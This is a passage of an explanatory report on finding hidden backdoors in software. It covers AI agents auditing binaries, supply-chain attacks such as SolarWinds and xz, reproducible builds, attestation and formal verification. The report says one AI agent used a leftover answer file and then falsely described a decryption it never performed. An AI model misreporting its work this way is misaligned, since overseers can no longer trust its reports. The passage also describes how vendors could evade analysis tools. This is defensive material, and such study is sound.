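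Researchers make the problem manageable by narrowing what they look for. Firmalice, a tool from 2015, looks for ways to bypass a login in device software. An analyst first marks an operation that should require a login, such as changing the settings. The tool ignores code that doesn't affect whether the program reaches that operation, then solves for inputs that reach it without a proper login. According to Kokkonis and colleagues, the analyst has to reverse-engineer the binary to find the right operation to mark. Firmalice will miss a backdoor that reaches an operation the analyst didn't mark.

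### Searching the code without running it

Static tools examine a program without running it. Stringer, a static tool from 2017, searches a binary for fixed pieces of text that the program compares with its input, and ranks them by how much code can be reached only if the input matches. A hard-coded password that unlocks a secret menu should rank highly.

Stringer usually finishes in seconds, but it found only four of the 17 backdoors in ROSA's test set. It also left an average of 308 pieces of text for an expert to examine, compared with seven inputs for ROSA. Each piece of text takes longer to examine than an input because the expert has to work out what the surrounding machine code does. Many backdoors do not depend on a distinctive piece of text. For example, Stringer missed the one in vsFTPd, which responded to any username containing a smiley.

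A hard-coded password is not always a backdoor. Earlier research had described hard-coded credentials in a TRENDnet device, but Kokkonis and colleagues found that they were a harmless workaround for users who had left their login details empty.

HumIDIFy, another tool from 2017, compares a program with a profile of what that type of program should do. A web server, for instance, should not use certain kinds of network connection. This comparison can expose a hidden extra service, but not a secret password, because a web server is supposed to check passwords.

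Sasaki and Shimada recommend using several such methods together. Fuzzing and symbolic execution both fail against a backdoor locked with strong cryptography, but a static search might still point a reviewer to the unexplained check.

### AI agents with reverse-engineering tools

An AI agent is a language model that can run programs and choose its next step based on the results. Unlike the tools above, it can in principle do an analyst's whole job, including deciding whether a suspicious function has a legitimate purpose.

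Grabowski and colleagues used a benchmark called BinaryAudit to test whether AI agents could find planted backdoors. One member of the team, Michał Kowalczyk, had also examined the Newag trains. The altered programs included a web server and a program for remote logins. The agents received each program as a binary, along with two reverse-engineering tools, Radare2 and the US National Security Agency's Ghidra. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor, so it could not score just by guessing that a backdoor existed.

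In one task, the altered web server ran any command that arrived in a secret field of a web request. Claude Opus 4.5 found the backdoor within five minutes. It first searched the files for suspicious words, without success. It then listed the system functions that the server's libraries used and found one that runs shell commands. It traced that function to the code that called it, translated the code into a readable form, and confirmed that the server used it.

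Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original results, failed to identify an equally crude backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. Seven added lines ran any command contained in a certain type of network message. The agent found the right function and saw that it started a shell, but dismissed this as dnsmasq's normal way of running scripts without checking where the command came from. Some of the Hack-a-Vote students had made a similar mistake.

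Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the benchmark's public leaderboard, shows that models with similar scores can have different false alarm rates. Opus 4.6 found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also found 49% but raised false alarms on 17% of clean binaries, while GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest setting, found 46% and raised none.

A low false-alarm rate is worth little by itself, because a tool that never reported anything would raise no false alarms. Quesma's *BinaryAudit / gpt-5* reports that GPT-5 correctly passed the clean versions of four programs on every attempt but found only 2% of the backdoors.

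The best model's score rose from 21% in March 2025 to 49% in February 2026, when the leaderboard's progress chart ends. Models have become much more capable since then, so these figures probably understate what the newest ones would find. But newer models have not always scored higher. GPT-5.4 found only 18% at its highest setting, far less than the older GPT-5.2-Codex.

The backdoors were also undisguised. One member of the team wrote on the forum Hacker News that "The tasks here are entry level" (the thread is reproduced on Brian Lovin's website). Another commenter predicted that the success rate would drop to zero if the attacker hid function names and scrambled the text in the binary, which any competent attacker would do.

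### What happens when the code is obfuscated

An experiment by the security company Quarkslab suggests that this prediction is too pessimistic. In 2026 its engineers gave AI agents, running first Claude Opus 4.6 and later Opus 5, a series of increasingly obfuscated binaries and asked them to recover text hidden inside. The agents took about 45 minutes on average to recover text from protected code. They found the routine that decoded the text, copied it out and ran it, without ever undoing the obfuscation.

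Recovering text that is known to be in a program is easier than deciding whether the program contains a backdoor, because agents can mistake harmless code for malware. Some of the binaries included harmless code that checked whether someone was debugging or tampering with the program. The agents repeatedly described this code as malware, and one reported finding a "reconnaissance and network beaconing backdoor". Many commercial products contain similar protections, so an agent auditing them could easily raise the same false alarm.

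The agents' reports also did not reliably describe what they had done. One agent found an answer file that the engineers had left behind by mistake, returned the correct text, and gave a fluent account of a decryption it had never performed. The reports were worded just as confidently when their conclusions were invented as when they were right.

A tester can deal with this by accepting a finding only if it comes with an input that triggers the backdoor when someone else runs the program. This check does not help when an agent reports that a program is clean, because no single input can show that a program has no backdoor. The tester would have to check the agent's records to see which functions it actually examined.

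Quarkslab also recommends that code meant to resist such agents return a plausible wrong answer when it detects an analyst's tools, and never crash or refuse to run. A vendor could use the same technique to hide a backdoor, much as Volkswagen's software made the exhaust cleaner during the official test.

### Claude Mythos and the US government's code

The US government has begun to use a more capable model on its own software. In June 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, received full access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though the White House had not yet set clear limits on how the agency should use it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*).

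*US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three people who told Reuters that by July CISA was using Mythos to scan government code for flaws that foreign spies or criminals could exploit. IT之家's *消息称美机构采用Anthropic Mythos模型对政府软件开展安全审计* (2026), a Chinese account of the Reuters story, adds that a CISA team that stages mock attacks on government departments was doing the scanning. Two of the sources said the scans had found a large number of flaws but gave no details. The News International's *Why the US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that the amount of code scanned was unconfirmed.

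An earlier government test found vulnerabilities in classified systems, but it was unclear whether anyone could have exploited them immediately, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US gov systems*.

These accounts cover vulnerabilities in general and do not mention deliberate backdoors. Nobody knows how many flaws the model missed, so the number it found does not give a detection rate. The work is still relevant to deniable backdoors, since a tool that is good at finding mistakes should also find planted flaws that look like mistakes. CISA is examining code that the government already holds, an advantage few buyers share.

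### How false alarms add up

Even a low false-alarm rate can make a tool impractical for a large program. Suppose a product has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a backdoor, and a tool checks each function separately. The tool has a 90% chance of flagging the function with the backdoor, and it wrongly flags 1% of the others. The tester should expect about 100 false alarms. At two hours each, investigating them would take an analyst 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work, and there would still be a 10% chance that the tool had missed the backdoor.

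The balance changes as the tool becomes more precise:

| Clean functions wrongly flagged | Expected false alarms | Hours spent on them | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 200 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 2 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 90% |

The last column assumes that the product contains a backdoor. If only one product in ten does, even the most precise tool in the table will raise slightly more false alarms than correct ones across all products.

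Grabowski and colleagues thought that a practical detector should wrongly flag fewer than 0.001% of clean programs. For a program of 10,000 functions, that means a false-alarm rate of about one in a billion per function. BinaryAudit's 33 tasks are far too few to show that a tool meets this target. By the rule of three, a tool would have to check about 300,000 clean programs without a false alarm to show it with 95% confidence.

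The time needed to dismiss a false alarm depends on what the report contains. ROSA provides the suspicious input and the unexpected system calls, so an expert can dismiss a false alarm in about two minutes, or 100 of them in little more than three hours. An AI agent that supplies a working trigger with each finding would save a similar amount of time.

A hostile vendor could also exploit false alarms by filling its product with strange but harmless code and preparing an innocent explanation for each piece. Testers who had accepted 50 such explanations might well accept another for the real backdoor, especially if they were running out of time.

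### DARPA's attempt to make vetting practical

The US military's research agency, DARPA, ran a programme on this problem in the 2010s. According to DARPA's *VET*, the programme aimed to show that analysts could determine whether the software on phones, printers and other commercial devices was free of broad classes of hidden malicious functions. The agency wanted methods cheap enough for a large organisation to check every device and update.

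In a 2015 presentation, the programme's manager described the work in three parts. Analysts would first list the malicious functions an adversary might want in a particular device. They would then use tools to rule out each one. Finally, they would check that each device in use was running the approved software, even if its maker had rigged it to falsely report that it was. The second part produced Firmalice. DARPA's page lists the programme as complete but gives no results, so it is unclear how close the researchers came to the goal.

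DARPA did release results from APAC, a related programme on Android apps. *Demonstrating the Absence of Malice in Commodity Software* (Fraser, 2015) reports that after three years, an analyst using the new tools could vet about one app per working day with at least 80% accuracy. A control group using existing tools was far less accurate.

These apps were harder tests than most because DARPA paid separate teams to hide malicious functions in them. One was a video game that normally spent 30 seconds searching the local network for other players. When triggered, it searched for eight hours, long enough for the owner to carry the phone into a private network and expose that network. The team had split the malicious code into 30 to 40 pieces scattered through the program. Fraser argued that without such opponents, researchers tend to build tools that work perfectly on unrealistically narrow problems.

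The game had about 10,000 lines of code, and another of the apps had 15,000. If these sizes were typical, the analysts covered between 1,250 and 1,900 lines an hour, more than ten times the estimated speed of the Hack-a-Vote students. Even if large products were as easy to analyse as small apps, a product with 30 million lines would take 24,000 hours at 1,250 lines an hour, or 15 years for one person working 1,600 hours a year.

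### Planted backdoors and real ones

ROSA and LILY both found backdoors planted by researchers more often than those used by real adversaries. With its standard starting inputs, ROSA found the planted ones in 94% of runs and the real ones in 79%. On single code changes, LILY caught the planted ones in 92% of runs and three real ones in 83%. These differences suggest that real backdoors may be harder to find, but the comparison is rough because the samples are small and the Belkin router alone accounts for most of the gap in ROSA's results.

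Even the real backdoors are an unrepresentative sample, because people had already found all of them, mostly without such tools. The most elaborate recent example, in xz, was discovered because it slowed computers down, and ROSA's designers had to leave it out of their tests. The published rates therefore apply mainly to backdoors whose makers relied on nobody looking closely. A buyer can reasonably use these rates to estimate the chance of catching a forgotten debug password or a crude secret command, but not a backdoor that a state agency has designed to escape these tools.

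ROSA and LILY are also free to download, so a vendor can test a backdoor against them even if it has no say in the buyer's test. Fraser considered vetting finished software a rare case where the defender has the advantage, because the adversary has to hand over its program and hope that it evades "an unknown set of analyses". The defender loses that advantage if the vendor approves the testers' tools in advance. A buyer can recover some of it by keeping a copy of the binary and testing it with tools, starting inputs and AI models that the vendor did not know about when it released the program.

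## How can a tester show that the code it examined is the code customers run?

Reviewers and tools can find a backdoor only in the code they examine. Suppose a team catches 80% of the backdoors in any source code it reads. If there is a 50% chance that a backdoor is in that code rather than added at a later step, the team's overall detection rate is 40%. The rate falls to zero if the vendor deliberately gives the team code without the backdoor.

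Someone can insert a backdoor after the programmers have finished, when the vendor packages the source code, builds the binary or sends an update. Testers have better methods for this problem than for recognising a disguised backdoor, because they can often compare two files and tell for certain whether they match.

### SolarWinds: a backdoor added during the build

Orion, a program made by the company SolarWinds, helps organisations manage their computer networks. In 2019 intruders got into the system SolarWinds used to build it. According to Krebs on Security (2021), they first inserted test code, which SolarWinds unknowingly sent to customers in an October 2019 update. By February 2020 they were inserting a backdoor, later named Sunburst.

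CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes the tool the intruders used to insert the backdoor into Orion. Once a second, the tool checked whether Microsoft's build program was running on the server. When that program started to build Orion, the tool replaced one source file with a version containing the backdoor, waited for the build to finish, and put the original back. A failed build would have made the developers investigate, so before replacing the file, the tool checked that it was the expected version. The intruders also suppressed any compiler warnings that their code might cause.

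SolarWinds then signed the update and distributed it as usual. The signature showed that the update came from SolarWinds, but not that it matched the company's source code. Anyone reading the stored source would have found nothing wrong, because the malicious file was there only while the build ran.

The security company FireEye, itself a victim, discovered the backdoor while tracing how intruders had got into its network. The first sign of them was an alert in late November 2020 that someone other than the employee had registered a second phone to receive an employee's login codes. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, told Congress that more than 100 people worked on the investigation (Mandia (2021), *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia*). They traced the intruders back to a server running Orion but could see nothing wrong there, so they decided to take the whole product apart. Mandia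 said in an interview that the update contained over 18,000 files, more than 4,000 of them executable (WGBH (2020), *How a cybersecurity firm uncovered the massive computer hack*). His analysts translated these into millions of lines of readable code and found the backdoor there.

Binary analysis therefore worked, but only after a break-in gave experts a reason to examine this product, and by then the backdoor had been in circulation for months.

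### xz: a release package that differed from the public code

xz Utils is a set of open-source compression tools included in most Linux systems. In 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements. Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, describe how another account complained about slow releases and put pressure on the maintainer, Lasse Collin, who ran the project unpaid in his spare time. Tan became a co-maintainer.

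In February 2024 Tan added the backdoor to the public source repository inside two compressed files that were supposedly for testing. The files did nothing without a script that unpacked them and built their contents into the library. Tan included that script only in the release packages, which maintainers can upload by hand. Linux distributions built the software from those packages, so they got the backdoor, while anyone who built it from the repository got a clean library.

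The difference between package and repository did not look suspicious, because many C projects add ready-made build scripts to their release packages. Lins and colleagues examined about 61 Debian packages that popular internet servers depend on. Only ten used the archive the hosting site automatically generates from the repository, and for nine the team could not identify exactly where the code came from.

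Andres Freund, a developer who does not consider himself a security researcher, found the xz backdoor because remote logins were using too much processor time. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, his announcement on 29 March, Freund (2024) explained that the code was built to frustrate investigators. A script added the backdoor only when someone was building a Debian or RPM package for 64-bit PC processors, and the backdoor stayed inactive if it detected certain debugging tools. Few distributions had included the affected versions yet, and those that had mostly did so in pre-releases.

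Rebuilding the software independently would have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because a clean machine working from the stored source would have produced a different binary. It would not have exposed the xz backdoor because, as Lins and colleagues point out, a reproducible build does not help if it starts from a compromised source package. A tester therefore also has to compare the package with the repository.

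Matching a release package to its source code can be difficult. Reproducible Builds (2026), a monthly report from a project that promotes the technique, describes a tool called VCAligner that does this by comparing the package's contents with the repository. Its developers tried it on 2,984 popular Python packages. Looking up the version label worked for about 85% of them. For the rest, auditors would have had more than 10.3 million code changes to check, which VCAligner reduced to under 65,000.

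Another defence is to restrict what each phase of the build can do. *Build Code is Still Code* (2026) proposes running the phases in a sandbox that isolates them from each other, and shows how this would have kept the xz backdoor out of the finished library.

### Making two builds identical

A reproducible build gives the same binary, bit for bit, whenever anyone repeats it. A tester builds the reviewed source on its own machine and compares the binary's hash with that of the vendor's binary. If the hashes match, the vendor's build added nothing that the tester's build didn't also add.

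Most builds don't start out reproducible, even when nobody has tampered with them. Imagine a build that writes the current time to a text file, compiles a program that displays when it was compiled, and packs both into an archive stamped with the date. Repeating it a minute later changes all three files. Holger Levsen, who has worked on Debian's reproducible builds since 2014, lists timestamps as by far the most common cause, followed by the names of the folders in which the build ran (Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*). Each cause has a usual remedy:

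| Why two builds differ | Usual remedy |
|---|---|
| The build records the current date or time | Give every tool the same fixed date, such as that of the last source change |
| The system lists files in no fixed order | Sort the list before using it |
| The compiler records the path of the build folder | Tell it to omit the path or replace it with a standard one |
| A tool uses random numbers | Start the random number generator from the same value each time |
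| The program copies uninitialised memory into a file | Correct the bug by setting the memory to a known value |
| The vendor adds a digital signature | Compare the files without the signature |

In May 2026, Debian's rebuilders could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in its next release. Nobody could reproduce 60 of the 2,268 packages on Levsen's own computer. That month Debian began blocking new packages that cannot be reproduced and existing ones that no longer can be, although Gevers (2026) said in *bits from the release team* that the team would grant exceptions.

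Other software is far behind. The Reproducible Builds report summarises two studies from 2026. *No Snake Oil* (2026) examined 12,180 popular releases of Python packages with two automatic rebuilding tools. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) covers 18,904 versions of Android apps that had all been reproducible when F-Droid, an open-source app store, published them. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) covers Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run.

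| Software | Identical when rebuilt |
|---|---|
| Debian's next release, PC processors | 97.2% |
| Security updates for Debian's current release, PC processors | 82.7% |
| F-Droid apps that were once reproducible | 78% |
| Python packages | 15.4% with one tool, 19.1% with the other |
| Docker images | 2.7% |

The F-Droid figure reflects both failed rebuilds and mismatches. The researchers could rebuild only 83% of the app versions, mainly because components the apps needed had disappeared, and 94% of those rebuilds matched. A buyer who may want to check a binary years later should therefore store the build tools and components along with the source code.

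Many of the mismatches are harmless. *No Snake Oil* describes a tool that ignores certain differences according to fixed rules, and it accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that started from equivalent source. *They don't care about this* (2026) calls the looser standard semantic reproducibility, meaning that two binaries behave identically although their contents differ. This standard is reasonable for catching intruders at scale, but it is riskier against a hostile vendor, because somebody has to judge which differences don't matter and the vendor can try to hide a backdoor among them.

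### Large commercial products

Matching source to binary is especially difficult for commercial products with tens of millions of lines of code. When the Banbury reviewers criticised Huawei's builds, the software developer John Gilmore objected that hardly anyone else had managed to match source to binary either (Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*).

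Huawei's engineers and a Canadian academic later described how they handled differences between builds of the same source code (Shi, Wen and colleagues, in *An Experience Report on Producing Verifiable Builds for Large-Scale Commercial Systems*). Where possible, they changed the source code or build instructions to remove the cause of a difference. More often, they used a tool that intercepts requests from the build programs and returns a fixed answer, such as the same time for every program. If they could not or should not remove a difference, as with digital signatures, they documented its location and cause for the auditors.

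The engineers tested the method on three Huawei systems. One of these was built for two platforms, and on one platform none of its 37 files matched between two builds without the method, while all of them matched with it. In the largest system, which had about 73,000 files, the share that matched rose from 88% to all but one file. Only seven files still differed across the three systems, and the engineers could explain every one. They then tried the method on 2,218 packages from the Linux distribution CentOS, which contained nearly 95,000 files. Matches rose from 86% to 95%, and the engineers could explain most of the remaining differences. After some adjustments, there were 52 files they could neither match nor explain.

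The eight matches that the Banbury centre verified in 2019 relied on this method. The auditors received a virtual machine containing the source code, the compilers and the intercepting tool, ran the build themselves, and compared the result with the released product. They could also remove entries from the tool's list to see what changed.

This arrangement leaves some openings that a hostile vendor could use. One is that the vendor supplied the compilers. Another is the number of files to check, since a tester could examine seven by hand, whether or not they had been explained, but not thousands. Some components also came from other companies that did not share their source code, so the engineers could record only the names and versions. A match shows that such a component is the same in both builds, but not what it contains.

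### When the compiler contains the backdoor

If a compiler adds a backdoor to everything it builds, two builds with that compiler will match and both will contain the backdoor. The compiler that Ken Thompson described in 1984 also had no trace of the backdoor in its own source code.

Thompson's compiler recognised two programs. When it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password. When it compiled a new version of itself, it added the code for both tricks. After building a binary from source that contained the tricks, Thompson could delete them from the source, because the binary would insert them again every time somebody used it to compile the clean version. Reading the source of the login program or the compiler would then not reveal the backdoor.

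The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed a test for this attack, called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and expanded in his 2009 doctoral dissertation. The tester needs the source code of the suspect compiler and a second compiler from an independent maker. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler was built by an earlier copy of itself, the test works like this:

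1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler. The result should be identical to the suspect compiler. If it is not, the tester has to find out why before continuing.
2. Compile the same source with the independent compiler. The result is a new compiler, which will differ from the suspect one bit for bit because another program translated it. But it should behave as the source prescribes.
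3. Compile the source again, this time with the new compiler from step 2.
4. Compare the result of step 3 with the suspect compiler.

If the suspect compiler matches its source code, it and the new compiler are two translations of the same program, so they must produce the same output from the same input. In step 1, the suspect compiler produced a copy of itself from the compiler's source, so the new compiler must produce the same copy from that source in step 3. If the suspect compiler contains Thompson's tricks, it will add them to its copy but the new compiler will not, so the files will differ.

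A match proves that the suspect compiler corresponds to its source code, but somebody still has to read the source to check whether it is harmless. The proof holds only if the independent compiler does not contain a matching backdoor and the computer running the test does not interfere. The independent compiler can be slow, old or full of bugs, as long as it translates this one program correctly. A tester who doubts it can repeat the test with a third compiler, which an attacker would also have had to corrupt in the same way.

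Wheeler proved mathematically that the method works under these assumptions and tried it on four compilers. They included GCC, the most widely used open-source C compiler, and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test exposed. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match because an ordinary bug or a timestamp can also cause one.

The method requires the compiler's source code, which makers of commercial compilers may refuse to provide. An alternative is to build the compiler from source, starting with a program short enough for a person to check by hand. Developers of the Linux distribution Guix can do this in a long series of steps that begins with a 357-byte program. A buyer can also skip the comparison and install the binary that its own tester built, if the vendor allows this and the device accepts software without the vendor's signature.

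### From one binary to every customer's device

Even a perfect match covers only the binary the tester compared. The vendor could have given the tester a clean device and sent a different one to the customer it wants to spy on.

A tester can make it harder for the vendor to supply special code by buying the product anonymously through an ordinary shop or an intermediary, so that the vendor cannot tell which sale to treat differently. Customers at risk can hide their identity in the same way. In 2015 Cisco's security chief, John Stewart, said the company had shipped some equipment to addresses with no connection to the real customer, so that spies could not identify and intercept it in transit. Anonymous buying is less practical for a telephone network, because the vendor often delivers and installs the equipment itself.

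The tester can also choose devices at random from those already in use, when it is too late for the vendor to prepare them. Where possible, the tester should read the stored software directly from the memory chip, because an altered device can return a clean copy when the software is read through the device itself.

If the vendor has altered a fraction f of all devices, a randomly chosen device is clean with probability 1 − f. The probability that n randomly chosen devices are all clean is (1 − f)^n, so the probability of finding at least one altered device is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If 1% of devices are altered and the tester checks 300, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

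| Share of devices altered | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Nearly 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 29,956 |
| One in a million | 0.03% | About 3 million |

The formula assumes that the total number of devices is much larger than the sample, and that the tester recognises any altered device in the sample. The second assumption can fail if the vendor has many legitimate versions in circulation, as Huawei did.

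Random checks can catch a backdoor in a large share of devices but are very unlikely to catch one sent to a single customer. If a vendor has altered one device out of 100,000, a tester would have to check 95,000 of them for a 95% chance of finding it. A likely target has better odds if it checks its own equipment. If a ministry owns 200 routers and the vendor has altered 20 of them, checking 29 at random gives it more than a 95% chance of finding at least one.

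### Transparency logs

Updates give the vendor an easier way to single out a customer, because its server can send one device a different file from everyone else's. Customers can catch this by comparing the hashes of the updates they receive. A transparency log makes that comparison automatic. The vendor has to enter the hash of every release in a public list, and customers' devices install only files whose hashes are on it. The vendor can still make a special version for one target, but anyone who checks the list can see that an extra version exists.

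The log is useful only if nobody can secretly change it, so operators arrange its entries in a tree. They hash the entries in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single hash remains at the top, which depends on every entry below it. To prove that a release is in the log, the operator supplies the other hashes that the device needs to recalculate the top hash from that entry. For a log with a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged.

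A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one only to the target. Independent organisations can prevent this by acting as witnesses. Each witness signs a new top hash only after checking that it extends the last one, and devices accept only a top hash that enough witnesses have signed.

A log makes a release visible, but somebody still has to examine it. *Software Distribution Transparency and Auditability* (2017) proposes monitors that rebuild every changed package and raise an alarm if the hash differs from the published one. Lins and colleagues recommend that each log entry also identify the exact version of the source code, which the monitors need for the rebuild. A vendor that keeps its source code secret can still take part by publishing only the hashes and having an outside laboratory with access to the source state which hash belongs to the version it reviewed.

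Without such rebuilding, a log would not have stopped either backdoor described above. SolarWinds and the xz project released the affected versions to everyone through their normal channels, so the log would have listed them like any other release.

### Remote attestation

A log lists the versions a vendor has released, and remote attestation shows which of them a particular machine is running. In the usual design, as Sasaki and Shimada describe it, a security chip hashes the machine's start-up program before it runs. The start-up program then hashes the operating system, which in turn hashes the applications. The chip signs the results, and a remote computer checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones. It is hard to alter a program without detection because another program records its hash before it starts.

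If the vendor calculates the expected hash from software that already has a backdoor, every device running that software will pass the comparison. Sasaki and Shimada therefore suggest that an independent inspector calculate the hash while examining the software, and put it in a signed certificate that also lists the detection methods used and their settings. A network could then refuse any device whose hash has no certificate. They had not built the system when they proposed it.

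Attestation also depends on the chip keeping its signing key secret. In 2025 academic researchers extracted these keys from Intel server processors with equipment costing less than $1,000. An attacker with such a key can sign a false report. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a vendor that runs its own servers has. Because the hashes describe a program as it starts, they will not change if someone later takes control of it through a flaw.

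### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple combined most of these methods in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024. The service's servers process AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. They have to decrypt a user's data to work on it, so users need some assurance that the software does not keep the data or pass it on.

In October 2024 Apple released a research environment that lets anyone with a suitable Mac run, inspect and modify the server software in a virtual machine. By itself, this would still be a vendor-controlled test, since Apple supplies both the software and the virtual machine and could give researchers a clean version while running a different one on its servers.

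A public log and attestation make it difficult for Apple to give testers different software from what its servers run. Apple enters the hash of every production release in the log and has promised to publish the software within 90 days. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. Researchers can compare the hash of the software they are examining with the log. Requests also pass through a relay run by another company, which hides the user's network address, making it harder for Apple to direct one person's requests to a special server.

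The software could still detect the virtual machine and behave well only there, as Volkswagen's did in the laboratory. But the detection code would have to be in the published binary, where researchers could find it. They can keep that binary, analyze it with their own tools for as long as they like, and publish what they find. Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws.

Users still have to trust Apple, which designs the server chips and controls how they receive their signing keys. Apple has published source code for only some of the security-critical components, so researchers have to analyse the rest as binaries. Apple also writes and updates the iPhone software that checks the log and the attestations. A backdoor in the iPhone could skip the check or copy the data before sending it. Private Cloud Compute therefore gives strong evidence about which software the servers run,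 provided that the phone and the chips work as Apple says they do.

### Testing every update

A match between the examined code and the code customers run applies to only one version, so it must be shown again after every update. Sasaki and Shimada suggest inspecting only the changed parts and then renewing the certificate. This saves much work, but reviewers must also consider how the new code affects the old, as the shared counter in Juniper's firewalls showed.

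LILY, the tool that compares a program's behaviour before and after a change, can also help detect backdoors that arrive through a library. Kokkonis and colleagues ran the old version of each program with the old versions of the libraries it depends on, so such a backdoor can show up as a change in the program's behaviour. The xz backdoor reached its target, the remote login program, through a library.

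A buyer without the source code can compare the old and new binaries. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether language models could summarise the differences between a clean version of the xz library and one with the backdoor, then judge whether the change was malicious. GPT-5 correctly judged that it was. The smaller GPT-5 mini judged the change harmless from its own summary, but recognised the danger when it read GPT-5's. This single, famous case is weak evidence of how the models would do with a new backdoor, because they may have known about it from their training data.

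Testing also takes time, and many updates repair flaws that attackers are already exploiting. If a vendor releases an update every month and testing takes two weeks, customers who wait for the result will run an outdated version about half the time. Customers can reduce the delay by having a computer rebuild the update and look up its hash in a log before they install it, which can be done within hours, and having reviewers read the changes afterwards.

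Rebuilding does not always reproduce urgent updates. Debian's rebuilders could reproduce 95.6% of the packages in its current release for PC processors, but only 82.7% of the security updates, which users have most reason to install at once. Just 15 source packages account for the failures among those updates, so the 82.7% figure could change quickly.

### Faithful copies of harmful code

Even when all the checks succeed, they show only that customers are running the code the testers examined, not that the code is harmless. Levsen makes the same point about Debian, where building insecure software reproducibly does not make it secure. If Jia Tan had put the missing script in the public repository, every independent rebuild for the targeted systems would have matched and contained the backdoor. Juniper could have published its source code and logged every release, and its firewalls would still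 have used Dual_EC with the faulty loop.

These checks take away a hostile vendor's easiest option, showing the testers one program and selling another. The vendor then has to put the backdoor in the code the testers will read and hope they do not recognise it.

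## Can the absence of a backdoor be proved?

If a mathematical proof could show that a program has no backdoor, buyers would not have to rely on testers to recognise a disguised one. No method can settle the question for every program, but researchers have proved strong security properties of some programs. For a long time, such proofs took experts years for a few thousand lines of code. In 2026 AI systems made them much less work, and deciding what to prove became the harder part.

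### What no detector can do

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way, unless all programs behave that way or none do. Some programs open a root shell in response to a secret input and others don't, so nobody can write a tool that correctly determines, for every program, whether it has such a backdoor.

Rice's theorem follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing had shown that no program can answer this in every case. Suppose someone had written a function called `halts` that could. Someone else could then write this:

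```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        loop_forever()
```

When `contrary` runs on its own code, it loops forever if `halts` reports that it will finish, and finishes if `halts` reports that it will loop forever. Either result contradicts the report, so `halts` cannot exist.

Now suppose someone had a perfect backdoor detector. To learn whether a program P finishes on an input x, they could write a program that runs P in isolation, ignores the result and then opens a backdoor:

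```
run_isolated(P, x)
open_backdoor()
```

If a backdoor works only when another program, P, finishes running, then a detector that could always tell whether the backdoor works, whatever P is, would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so no perfect detector exists. Strictly, the theorem applies only to computers with unlimited memory, but even a device with one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, which is far too many to check.

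The theorem leaves several options. A tool can give correct answers for many programs and no answer for the rest. An analyst can prove something about one program, because the theorem only rules out a single method that works for all programs. Programmers can write code that is easy to check, for example by limiting every loop to a fixed number of passes. A buyer can refuse software that comes without a proof, so that the vendor has to deal with any code that is hard to analyse.

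A proof also removes the need to determine intent. Reviewers cannot tell a planted buffer overflow from an accidental one, but a proof that no input can overflow a buffer rules out both.

### How researchers verified seL4

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a specification, which is an exact statement of what it must do. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel. This is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. According to Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, the work had several stages:

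1. The researchers specified in formal logic what the kernel should do.
2. They proved that the C source code can do only what the specification allows, whatever input it receives.
3. They proved that the binary does what the C code prescribes, so nobody has to trust the compiler.
4. They proved that the kernel enforces its access rules, so that a program can neither change nor read data without permission.

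A program called a proof assistant checked the reasoning from the security properties down to the C code. Other automated tools checked the step from C to the binary.

The altered sudo program shows how this would catch a backdoor. Its specification might state that a command runs only if the typed password matches the stored one. The prover has to show this for all passwords at once, and the proof will fail because "let_me_in" runs the command whatever the stored password is. The proof would also fail if the vendor had stored the trigger as a hash, which defeats fuzzing and symbolic execution. The prover would have to show that no wrong password matches the hash, and one does. Nobody needs to find that password to see that the proof is missing. A missing proof is not evidence of a backdoor, though, since the cause may be an ordinary bug or the prover's lack of skill.

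The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the team verified 7,500 of them, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the kernel. The proof is 200,000 lines long and would fill about 3,500 printed pages. The project took about 25 person-years, including designing the kernel and developing new tools.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The proof takes for granted about 340 lines of ARM assembly code and 1,200 lines that start the system. It also assumes that the hardware works and that nobody has tampered with it, and that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. A hostile vendor would put a backdoor in one of these places. But at the Hack-a-Vote students' speed of 100 lines an hour, a reviewer could read the unverified code in about 15 hours, or perhaps a week if the assembly code proves difficult.

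### Proving that secrets cannot leak

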